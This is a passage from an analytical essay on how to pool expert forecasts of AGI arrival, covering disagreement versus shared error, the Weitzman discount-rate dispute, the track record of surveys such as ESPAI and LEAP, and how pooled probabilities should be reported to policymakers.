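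The amount of disagreement can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome. Whatever happens, the experts' average squared error equals the squared error of the panel's mean plus D, so it is at least D. In the two-expert example, D is 100, but the experts' own ranges imply an average squared error of 25. Even if AGI arrives in 2045, the year that minimizes their average squared error, each expert is wrong by ten years, twice the stated standard deviation.

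The same identity shows how overconfident the experts must be for pooling to give the right width. If s is the share of the pool's variance that comes from disagreement, the pool's width is about right when the experts' typical errors are √[(1 + s)/(1 − s)] times as large as their own ranges imply. The pool is too wide if their errors are smaller, and too narrow if they are larger.

| Panel | Disagreement's share | Least overconfidence the disagreement implies | Overconfidence at which pooling is about right |
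|---|---|---|---|
| Economists on GDP growth in 2030 | 16% | None | 1.2 times |
| LEAP experts, all quantile questions | 51% | 1.0 times | 1.75 times |
| The experts who answered 2035 and 2055 | 80% | 2 times | 3 times |
| ESPAI respondents on FAOL | About 90% | About 3 times | About 4.4 times |

In LEAP, disagreement supplies 51% of the variance. Panelists whose own ranges were realistic could disagree that much only if the panel's mean were almost exactly right on every question. No panel is that accurate, so LEAP's experts are probably overconfident on average, or some of them understood the questions differently. This inference is rough, because the 51% is an average over many questions and depends on fitted tails. But it is strong enough that the calibration theorem, which applies only to calibrated experts, carries little weight for LEAP.

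The case of FAOL is starker. Whatever year it arrives, the typical ESPAI respondent will miss it by at least three of their own standard deviations on the estimate's logarithmic scale. Either these respondents are extremely overconfident, and the range should widen, or they were not all forecasting the same event, and the report should give each event its own range. In both cases, it would be wrong to report the typical respondent's own range of 40–100 years.

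The objection to pooling is stronger for the economists' growth forecasts. If those economists were all calibrated, the pooled range for 2030 would be about 1.2 times as wide as it should be. That error is modest, and a range that is somewhat too wide usually does less harm than one that leaves out half of expert opinion. We would have to check AI forecasters' past forecasts to learn whether their errors exceed their stated ranges, and by how much.

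### Errors that experts share

Pooling forecasts captures only the differences between experts. If they all make the same mistake, their forecasts agree but are all wrong, and the small spread looks like certainty.

A simple model divides each expert's error into a shared part and a personal part. Suppose each expert's error has a variance of v, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The shared part then has a variance of vr and the personal part a variance of v(1 − r). Differences between experts come only from the personal part, because subtracting one forecast from another cancels the shared part. The measured disagreement is therefore v(1 − r). Averaging a large group does the opposite. It cancels the personal parts and leaves the shared part, so the variance of the average's error is vr. Dividing one by the other gives

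error of the average = disagreement × √[r/(1 − r)]

where both quantities are standard deviations. The next table applies this to a large panel whose central dates have a standard deviation of 15 years.

| Correlation between experts' errors | Measured disagreement | Typical error of the group's average | Typical error of one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 years | 7.5 years | 17 years |
| 0.5 | 15 years | 15 years | 21 years |
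| 0.8 | 15 years | 30 years | 34 years |

A survey would look the same in all three rows. Disagreement overstates the error of the group's average when the correlation is below 0.5 and understates it when the correlation is above 0.5, and the central dates don't show which is true. Surveying more people doesn't help either. If every pair of experts has the same correlation r, even an unlimited number of experts provides only as much information as 1/r independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the 1,714 people who answered ESPAI's HLMI question would provide about as much information as two independent experts.

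AI forecasters can easily be wrong together because they extrapolate from the same trends and read the same reports. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If the 2023 date is nearer the truth, the researchers surveyed in 2022 were wrong as a group by about a decade, and the spread of their answers did not reveal the error. The form of a question can also bias everyone who sees it in the same direction. The spread among people asked about fixed years could not have shown that the other form of the question would have produced a date 17 years earlier.

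Economists encountered this problem in forecasts of growth and inflation, where a financial crisis or an oil shock makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, split each forecast error into a common shock and an individual one. They showed that the uncertainty of the aggregate forecast is the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect in future common shocks. Disagreement is therefore a better proxy for uncertainty when the forecasting environment is stable and the forecast is short-term. Forecasts of AI timelines meet neither condition. They extend decades ahead, and a war over chip factories, an international pause on training or an unexpected algorithm could move every expert's date at once.

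Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021) apply the same split to the uncertainty a policymaker should see. In *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, they compare the error of the average forecast, which for a large panel contains only common shocks, with the error of a randomly chosen forecaster, which also contains personal shocks. They argue that a policymaker should use the second, larger figure. Their reasons include that more disagreement among experts may itself signal more uncertainty, and that statisticians who average several models already count the differences between models as uncertainty. Central banks also publish uncertainty bands around their forecasts, which need to be calibrated to keep the public's trust.

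For AI timelines, the wider figure is safer to report because the disagreement looks more like a few rival models than like independent noise. In the middle row of the table, the average forecast is typically wrong by 15 years and a randomly chosen expert's by 21. A policymaker who relies on the average faces an error of 15 years, so the narrower figure is right if the experts' personal errors are independent and cancel out. But if the experts hold a few rival models, the average lies between the models and doesn't get closer to the correct one as more experts join each side.

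Even the wider figure includes shared error only to the extent that experts allowed for it in their own ranges. An expert who thinks the whole field may be misreading the trend will give a wide range, and pooling keeps that width. If nobody on the panel considers that possibility, the pooled range will be too narrow, even with their disagreement included. When experts are overconfident and their forecasts are close together, Howerton and colleagues suggest averaging only the outer forecasts. This widens the range, but not beyond the panel's most extreme forecasts. Allowing for shared error that the panel didn't consider requires other evidence, such as the size of the panel's past errors. Close agreement about when AGI will arrive therefore doesn't justify a narrow range by itself.

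### The dispute over discount rates

A dispute in climate economics shows how much can depend on how we interpret disagreement. Economists compare future costs and benefits with present ones by applying a discount rate, which reduces an amount more the further in the future it falls. Over long periods, small differences in the rate have large effects. A pound in 100 years is worth about fifty times as much today at a rate of 1% as at 5%.

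In 2001 the economist Martin Weitzman published a survey that asked PhD-level economists which discount rate to use for projects to mitigate climate change. The 2,160 answers ranged from −3% to 27% and averaged about 4%. Weitzman averaged the discount factors (the present value of one future pound at each rate) rather than the rates, much as a linear pool averages probabilities rather than years.

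Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, illustrate the effect with two experts who give discount rates of 1% and 7%. At the average rate of 4%, a pound in 100 years is worth 1.8 pence today. But it is worth 37 pence at 1% and less than a tenth of a penny at 7%, so the average value is about 18 pence, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%. The lowest rate has more influence on the average value the further ahead the payment is. Applied to the whole survey, Weitzman's method gives rates that fall from 4% for the near future to 2.4% at 100 years and 1.3% at 400.

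Freeman and Groom object that Weitzman's question could be understood in two ways. Economists could have read "interest rate" as a request to forecast future market rates, or read the mention of climate change as a request for a moral judgment about what people today owe to later generations. If the answers were moral judgments, asking more economists measures the disagreement better but doesn't reduce it, and Weitzman's falling rates are defensible, though still contentious. If the answers were forecasts, their differences are errors in estimating one true rate, and each additional expert helps to cancel them. The uncertainty that matters is then the error of the average, not the spread of the answers. With 2,160 independent forecasters, that error is almost zero, and the rate stays near 4% at every horizon.

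To allow for economists copying one another's mistakes, Freeman and Groom recalculated the rates as if the survey contained as few as 12 independent experts. The 400-year rate was then 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% when Weitzman's method was applied to the same survey answers. Compared with the 12-expert case, Weitzman's method tripled the estimated damage from an extra ton of carbon emissions and raised the present value of the costs of decommissioning a later generation of nuclear power stations by 175%.

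The date of AGI is a fact that people will eventually learn, so the forecasting reading seems to apply, but under that reading the disagreement mostly cancels only if experts' errors are weakly correlated. If every pair of economists had the same correlation, 12 effective experts among 2,160 would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.08. For AI researchers, a correlation of 0.5 is at least as plausible, which would leave two effective experts, whose disagreement would cancel very little. Freeman and Groom's argument against widening is therefore strong for a large panel with mostly independent errors but weak for people who follow the same field and rely on the same few trends.

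They couldn't estimate the correlation, because Weitzman hadn't asked respondents how they reached their answers. He had encouraged them to reply off the top of their heads. Surveys of AI experts could do better with little extra work. They could ask some respondents the same question again after a few months to measure noise, and ask everyone which jobs or tasks they had in mind to find out whether they interpreted the event differently. They could also ask each person for a second date, assuming that AI research will soon be automated, to see how much of the disagreement comes from different views of what happens next.

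## What the record of past forecasts shows

The right width for a pooled range depends on how overconfident experts are and how often they make the same mistake. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival yet, but many other forecasts can now be checked against what happened, most of them in economics and politics and a growing number in AI.

### Disagreement among economists

*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that when economists' forecasts were further apart, their average also tended to be further from the truth. It used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects economists' forecasts of figures such as growth and inflation, to test the popular idea that a crowd is more accurate when its members disagree. Disagreement does make a crowd more accurate if the members' own errors stay the same size, because opposite errors cancel, but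 in the survey those errors tended to be larger when the economists disagreed more.

This is good evidence that disagreement is a warning sign. Part of the correlation may come from the forecasting horizon, though, because the same analysis found that forecasts made further ahead are more scattered and less accurate. Disagreement therefore partly measures how hard the question is. We already know that predicting when AGI will arrive is hard, so the correlation is less informative for AGI forecasts than for forecasts of next year's inflation.

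Economists also tend to err in the same direction as one another. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) examined more than ten thousand forecasting contests and rejected the usual explanation that averaging works because individual judgments scatter evenly around the true value. If most judgments err in the same direction, averaging does not remove the shared error. The crowd's mean beat every participant in only 1.5% of the contests, and its median did so in 2.6%. Unlike people forecasting AGI, these forecasters get frequent feedback on their errors.

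Averaging is still a sensible way to choose a central estimate. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports that the average is more accurate than a forecast picked at random from the crowd and often beats more complicated combinations. Like Hora, it also reports that pooling forecasts from a diverse crowd gives underconfident probabilities, so a pooled timeline could have a good central date but too wide a range.

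### The search for a better average

The best-known success for extremizing comes from geopolitical forecasting. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then extremized the result. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that most of LEAP's superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one of the tournament's years.

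The tournament was unusually well suited to extremizing, which means pushing the average forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Most questions closed within months, so the team could learn from outcomes how far to push. The forecasters also had different information about each question, which makes a simple average underconfident. Neither condition holds for forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

A much larger comparison suggests that methods that work well in one subject tend not to work as well in others. In *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms challenges the predictability of wisdom* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026), 129 research teams designed algorithms for combining forecasts, four per team on average. The study ran them for six months on the forecasts of 1,182 people about economics, politics, climate and sports. Every algorithm faced the same conditions, and the organisers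 had registered their plan in advance, so nobody could report only the algorithms that did best.

The share of algorithms that significantly beat the plain mean and median varied by subject, and the gains were largest in politics and climate. Algorithms that did well in those two subjects also tended to keep doing well, but good performance was less lasting in economics and sports. The teams were overconfident about their own algorithms and about everyone else's. Of the design features they had expected to predict accuracy, only the use of earlier outcomes did so with any consistency. Algorithms that used these outcomes, usually to measure each forecaster's past errors or to train a model, were more accurate in politics and climate.

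The one feature that helped needs outcomes that don't exist for AGI, which makes it hard to find the best formula for AI timelines. Several of the weighting rules that failed to predict accuracy had earlier evidence in their favour, so an elegant theoretical argument for a method, or its success in one subject, is a weak reason to expect it to work in another.

### Early forecasts of AI progress

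The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes. Four of those were about AI's performance on tests, and AI did better on all four than most participants expected.

| Test | Probability experts gave the outcome | Probability superforecasters gave it |
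|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are the probabilities of doing at least as well as AI did, a calibrated forecaster's answers should average about 50% over many questions. On four independent questions, an average as low as the experts' 25% would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and one as low as the superforecasters' 10% about once in a thousand times. But the questions were not independent, because better language models drove progress on all of them. If they were perfectly correlated, the four results would count as one, and then 25% would be unremarkable and 10% only mildly surprising. The actual correlation is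 somewhere in between, and four results are too few to show where.

Combining the two groups' forecasts would have helped only a little. Their equally weighted average is about 17% across the four tests and 5% for the Olympiad. The superforecasters were wrong in the same direction as the experts, by a larger margin.

On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least thirty times as much as they did. Forecasters therefore make shared errors in both directions, and their underestimates of progress on AI tests did not simply come from a habit of caution.

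Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The participants' median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. But individuals did no better than simply predicting no change or assuming the current trend would continue. The median did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

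Asterisk's 2023 retrospective on ESPAI's first round was more favorable to the experts. In 2016 the survey asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk judged that they had neither underestimated nor overhyped progress overall, and called their forecasts "just right". By 2023 AI was writing high-school essays but still could not fold laundry or master the game Angry Birds. An overall verdict like this can hide large errors in both directions on individual milestones.

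Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published similarly mixed results from an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus that offered cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Whether they seemed too cautious or too optimistic therefore depended on the questions asked.

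### Stated ranges after one year

Unlike those results, a survey by the website AI Digest shows whether forecasters' own ranges were wide enough, at least for one year ahead. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers. The respondents were mostly junior, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They could add a range they thought 80% likely to contain the outcome, and a little over a third of those answering each question did.

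| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 66.3%, later updated to 72.6% | 86% |
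| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

About 77% of the roughly 900 ranges contained the outcome. If the errors were normally distributed, they were only about 1.06 times as large as the ranges implied. At that level of overconfidence, pooling gives the right width only if disagreement supplies about 5% of the variance. In LEAP it supplied half, so pooled ranges would probably have been too wide in this survey, much as the calibration theorems predict.

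The narrower method, reporting a typical respondent's 80% range, would have passed the test too. On every question, more than half of the respondents' ranges contained the outcome, so the median lower limit was below it and the median upper limit was above it. A report that gave those median limits would have been right on all seven questions (using the original OSWorld score). Pooled ranges would almost certainly have had the same record. Even for revenue, where 58% of respondents' ranges contained the outcome, the pooled range would have contained it if those respondents had given revenue at least that high an average probability of 18%.

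A perfectly calibrated method with 80% ranges would capture all seven outcomes about a fifth of the time, so a score of seven out of seven can't establish that either method's ranges are too wide. The sample is small because all 900 ranges rest on only seven outcomes.

Past forecasts of AI's real-world effects give some reason for wider ranges. Only 58% of respondents' ranges contained AI companies' actual revenue, which grew nearly fivefold in a year. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less well partly because there is less good data to extrapolate. The arrival of AGI has no past values to extrapolate, so forecasters are probably more overconfident about it than about next year's benchmark scores.

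Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but neither group was clearly more accurate. Across the five benchmarks, the first group's accuracy score averaged −0.014 and the second group's averaged +0.059, on a leaderboard where individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a gap that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

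This near-tie removes an easy way to narrow the range. If people with short timelines had been far better at forecasting benchmarks, a report could reasonably give them more weight. But two people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how closely benchmark scores track progress towards AGI, which the accuracy of benchmark forecasts can't settle.

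The AI Futures Project observed that respondents had been about right on benchmarks and that their median date for HLMI was 2030, which would "naively" put the world on course for HLMI in that year. But respondents with later dates scored just as well, so the same reasoning would support their dates equally. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 closed questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100.

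### LEAP's first results

LEAP's experts did worse than the AI Digest respondents, and they mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and about 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by then. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

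The median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%, about five years earlier than the median forecast. The score is a noisy measure because it represents only five of 15 problems.

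In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that an AI can complete with 80% success. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the institute was still collecting answers, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

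A report that included the disagreement among forecasters would have prepared readers somewhat better than one that gave only the median. A quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected at least 60% on the programming benchmark by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure.

Todd's review found that AI company leaders were the main group to have been too optimistic, and only by a little. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) likewise estimated that quantitative measures of AI were progressing at roughly 65% of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. On several of these measures, then, progress was faster than the typical panelist forecast but slower than the most aggressive forecasts. Pooling forecasts from the whole field would have given such outcomes some probability, and much more than pooling only a cautious panel's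 forecasts would have. When panelists share an error, the choice of panelists can therefore matter more than the method of combining their forecasts.

### The Millennium Prize question

One LEAP question, like AGI forecasts, concerned a discrete achievement with no series of earlier values. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one when LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve another or assist substantially in solving it. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The expert at the 90th percentile gave 44.5% by the end of 2027. For 2040, a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

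The event happened in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which proves that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of AI agents, with about 10,000 working at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counted Navier–Stokes as the second Millennium problem ever solved.

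The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have formally resolved the question, but the answer is almost certainly yes, because the question counts substantial assistance from AI as well as a solution. Some mathematicians dispute how OpenAI came to its approach, and OpenAI denies having used anyone else's work, but AI was involved on every account.

Other forecasters expected the event even later. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI round expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in 2050, 27 years later, VentureBeat reported. Todd gives the median from the 2024 round as about 2054, so the survey's date moved about four years later when the event was less than two years away. LEAP's median expert was closer, with a 50% year of about 2038 if we draw a straight line between the 2030 and 2040 figures. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus (2024) was December 2035 for a stricter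 question, which requires an AI operating independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the result as the work of mathematicians and AI models together, so the Metaculus question may stay open after LEAP's has closed.

The forecast LEAP's readers would have seen for 2027 depends on how the institute combined the experts' answers. The median is 10%. The pooled figure, which for a yes-or-no event is the mean, is higher because some experts gave much larger probabilities. If the logarithms of the experts' odds were normally distributed, a median of 10% and a 90th percentile of 44.5% would imply a mean of about 17%. Under the same assumption, the geometric mean of odds equals the median. The table also shows the result of extremizing with an exponent of 2. The last column is the squared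 difference between the probability and 100%, so lower is better.

| Summary | Chance by the end of 2027 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Median, extremized | 1% | 0.98 |
| Mean, extremized | 4% | 0.92 |
| Median, or geometric mean of odds | 10% | 0.81 |
| Mean (the pooled forecast) | About 17% | 0.69 |
| Expert at the 90th percentile | 44.5% | 0.31 |

The pooled forecast did better than the median, and extremizing did worst. But the event happened, so the methods rank by how high a probability they gave it. Even a method that used only the panel's highest forecasts would have looked better than the pooled forecast. If nobody had solved a problem by the end of 2027, the ranking would have been reversed.

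A reader who initially thought the 17% and 10% methods equally good should change their mind only slightly. A solution by the deadline was 1.7 times as likely under the 17% method, which raises the probability that this method is better from 50% to about 63%. If there had been no solution by then, the probability would have fallen to 48%. If the 17% method were right, it would take about 130 independent questions like this one to favour it by 20 to 1. This question also gets attention because the result was surprising, while people rarely write about 10% events that don't happen.

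The method also mattered less than it seems, because a government would probably have treated an early solution as unlikely whether it saw 10% or 17%. It would have been more informative to report that the typical expert put the chance at 10% and that one expert in ten put it close to 50%.

### How much room to leave for shared error

In the examples above, accounting for disagreement would have moved the forecasts in the right direction, but not far enough. The clearest example is the 2022 tournament, where two groups with different backgrounds and an incentive to be accurate both gave low probabilities to what happened. The largest timing error was in ESPAI, whose 2023 respondents expected a major mathematical proof to take nine times as long as it did. For HLMI, adding disagreement to a typical respondent's own uncertainty moves the year by which it has a 10% chance of arriving only from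 five years away to about four. If the HLMI forecast were too late by the same factor as the mathematics one, the median would fall from 20 years to a little over two.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not arrive within a little over two years of that survey, so the error in the mathematics forecast did not fully apply to it. Mathematics may be unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof, while many tasks in HLMI need physical skill or have no clear test of success. The record supports allowing for shared error at the early end of a range but doesn't show how much, and scaling every timeline by the largest past error would be a mistake.

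Surprises can also be misleading evidence of bias. A milestone that experts in 2023 placed 27 years away can enter the record by 2026 only by arriving early. If another milestone with the same forecast is going to arrive twenty years late, nobody will know until around 2070. Early arrivals therefore dominate the distant AI forecasts that have been resolved, even if the forecasts were unbiased. Questions with a fixed date, like those for the end of 2025, are a fair test because they count both fast and slow progress. Of the five benchmark forecasts for that date, the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high and the other four were close or somewhat too low.

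The scored forecasts also cover much shorter periods than the ones policymakers care about. One year is enough to test whether someone can extend a trend, but a 20-year forecast depends on whether the trend continues, and people who are good at extending trends may not be good at predicting when they will end. Most of the scored AI questions concern benchmarks, and people with short and long timelines disagree about how benchmark scores relate to the arrival of AGI. The outcomes also share a cause, so a year of rapid progress in language models can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once, and together those errors are little more than one piece of evidence.

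The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. They include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have done so, and experts gave 9%. Both groups thought this unlikely, though the experts' probability was nine times as high.

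## What policymakers are shown and what they need

Few ministers read a survey's methods section. They see a chart, a line in a newspaper or a paragraph in an official document, and whoever prepared it has already decided how much of the experts' disagreement to include.

### The band around the average curve

Grace and colleagues draw the ESPAI forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a curve inside a shaded band, which the legend calls a 95% confidence interval. The band is a bootstrap interval for the average curve. To make one, a statistician repeatedly draws a new sample at random from the original respondents, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all, and averages the curves in each sample. The band covers the middle 95% of these averages. A reader could easily mistake it for the range that contains 95% of researchers' forecasts, or the period in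 which HLMI is 95% likely to arrive.

On the fixed-years form of the question, respondents gave an average chance of 35% that HLMI would arrive within 20 years, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. Probabilities that average 35% can't have a standard deviation above 48 points, and about 850 people answered, so the standard error of the average is at most 48/√850, or 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average therefore runs from about 32% to 38% at its widest, which is less than a tenth of the span of the middle 70% of answers.

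Adamczewski thinks that Grace and colleagues interpret their band correctly but that casual readers may not. The caption explains why the band became thinner in 2023, but people who paste a chart into a briefing often omit the caption. Since the band narrows as more people answer, AI Impacts could make its next chart look more certain just by inviting more people. AI Impacts should report the precision of the average in the methods section and show the spread of respondents' curves in the chart.

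### Which date people quote

People who cite ESPAI usually leave out the gap between its dates for tasks and for jobs. Adamczewski checked the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2023 round. Seven gave a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, or for full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns jobs. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

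Adamczewski takes this as a sign that publishing two results leaves room for selective interpretation, but the count is small and doesn't quite show that. If readers were choosing the date that suited them, some should have chosen the late one. It seems more likely that nearly everyone copied the first number they saw, since HLMI comes first in the abstract. Some may still have chosen the early date deliberately, because at least three of the six articles are about catastrophic or existential risk, where an early date makes for a stronger introduction.

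Grace and colleagues can't easily fix this by putting the two dates closer together, because the dates are already in neighbouring sentences of the abstract and six of the seven articles still reported only one. It seems safer to assume that readers will keep only the first figure, and to choose one that does little harm on its own.

Summaries by a survey's own organisers can cause similar trouble. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a LEAP report and a short post about it. According to the post, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the full report "tells a very different story from the summary". Good Judgment works with superforecasters and has an interest in their reputation, so its complaint should be discounted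 somewhat. But a policymaker who had read only the post couldn't have judged who was right.

### What "AGI by 2050" leaves out

LEAP's headline date for AGI comes from a two-part question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it is that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it does. To count as AGI, an AI system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

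The date is therefore a forecast of when most of a panel will be convinced. That is a sensible way to settle the question later, and panelists gave real probabilities here, unlike in the 2025 question about progress scenarios. But the agreed date could easily be later than the one a government cares about. A company might use a qualifying system internally for months before selling it, and sceptical panelists might take another year or two to accept that it qualifies. The agreed date could also be earlier if panelists are impressed by a system that turns out to have gaps.

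The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by a given year is 0.8 times the conditional chance, meaning the chance if AGI does arrive this century. It therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Since 62.5% is halfway between them, a straight line between those points gives an overall 50% date of 2057 or 2058.

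This date is approximate. The real curve probably climbs faster at the start of that interval than at the end, which would make the date about a year earlier. The 80% and the conditional dates are also separate medians, and the experts who doubt that AGI will come this century may also be the ones who expect it late. The institute could calculate the exact answer from each expert's replies. By the same approximation, the 25% year moves from 2039 to about 2042, and the 75% year moves to between 2065 and 2100, a range that can't be narrowed further from the published figures.

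The published range of 2039 to 2065 probably leaves out disagreement between experts. The institute doesn't explain in its post how it calculated the range, but the two ends appear to be medians of the quantiles each expert gave, like the similarly worded figures in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

Disagreement accounted for about half of the variance across LEAP's earlier questions. If the same is true for AGI, a range that includes it should be about 1.4 times as wide. Widening the range by that factor on a log scale of years from 2026 gives roughly 2036 to 2073. The early end is only three years earlier, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 rises from about 2% to about 7%, after allowing for futures without AGI. Both percentages depend on the assumed shape of the tail. Even so, a reader who sees only the ends of the range will probably underestimate how much disagreement matters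 for the next few years.

The same survey asked about something closer to transformative AI, and that result deserves more prominence than it got. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. The top level is a "technology of the epoch", such as the rise of humans, and the level below it, technologies of the millennium, includes the industrial revolution. On average, experts gave 24% to the millennium level and 11% to the epoch level, which makes a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as the industrial revolution by 2040. Their chance of AGI by 2040, calculated from the median expert's answers, is only about 22%.

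Part of that gap comes from a difference in method. The institute reports averages on the impact scale, because a set of probabilities has to add up to 100%, and medians for AGI. The rest may reflect a belief that AI can change the world before it outperforms professionals at everything. A government concerned with the consequences of AI would want to see the 35% and know that it is an average.

### The chance of arrival before a deadline

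Governments need to know whether AGI is likely enough, soon enough, to justify acting now, and rarely need to know the year by which it is 50% likely to arrive. Suppose a precaution costs £15 million and would prevent £100 million of damage if AGI arrives by 2030, but is useless otherwise. It is worth taking if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 15%, because its expected benefit is then more than £15 million.

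The five invented forecasters give 69%, 23%, 11%, 5% and 2% for 2030. Their median, 11%, is below the threshold, and their pooled figure, 22%, is above it. Two of the five would take the precaution themselves. A report giving only the central year, 2040, would not help a policymaker decide whether to take it. Neither would the ranges, because both the typical forecaster's range (2035 to 2045) and the pooled range (2031 to 2058) start after 2030, and a reader might reasonably take either to mean that nothing needs doing yet.

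The pooled figure is the right one for a government that has no reason to trust one forecaster more than another, because it gives the average damage the precaution would prevent, which is £22 million. If the most worried forecaster's estimate rose from 69% to 99%, that average would rise by £6 million, but the median estimate would stay at 11%.

But a minister who is about to spend £15 million should know that the pooled figure depends heavily on one person. If the government decided that the most worried forecaster was overconfident and replaced their 69% with 40%, the pool would fall to 16%, barely above the threshold. The average of the other four forecasters is 10%.

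The same thing happens with real answers. On ESPAI's fixed-years form in 2023, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within ten years and the average was 18%, which puts the two figures on opposite sides of the 15% threshold. About one respondent in seven gave at least 50%. The form of the question also matters. On the fixed-probabilities form, a straight line between the median answers gives about 23% within ten years, so even the median respondent would take the precaution.

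80,000 Hours argues for acting on a minority view by comparing it to a flight. If 30% of experts say that your plane will explode and 70% say it won't, you wouldn't treat the lack of consensus as a reason to board. This is the most persuasive form of the pooling argument, because a cancelled flight does far less harm than an explosion. The argument doesn't carry over to every precaution. With a threshold of 2%, all five invented forecasters would support the precaution, so the method of combining their forecasts would be irrelevant. With a threshold of 30%, only one would support it, and both the median and the pooled probability would be too low. The method matters only when the threshold falls between the median and the pooled probability.

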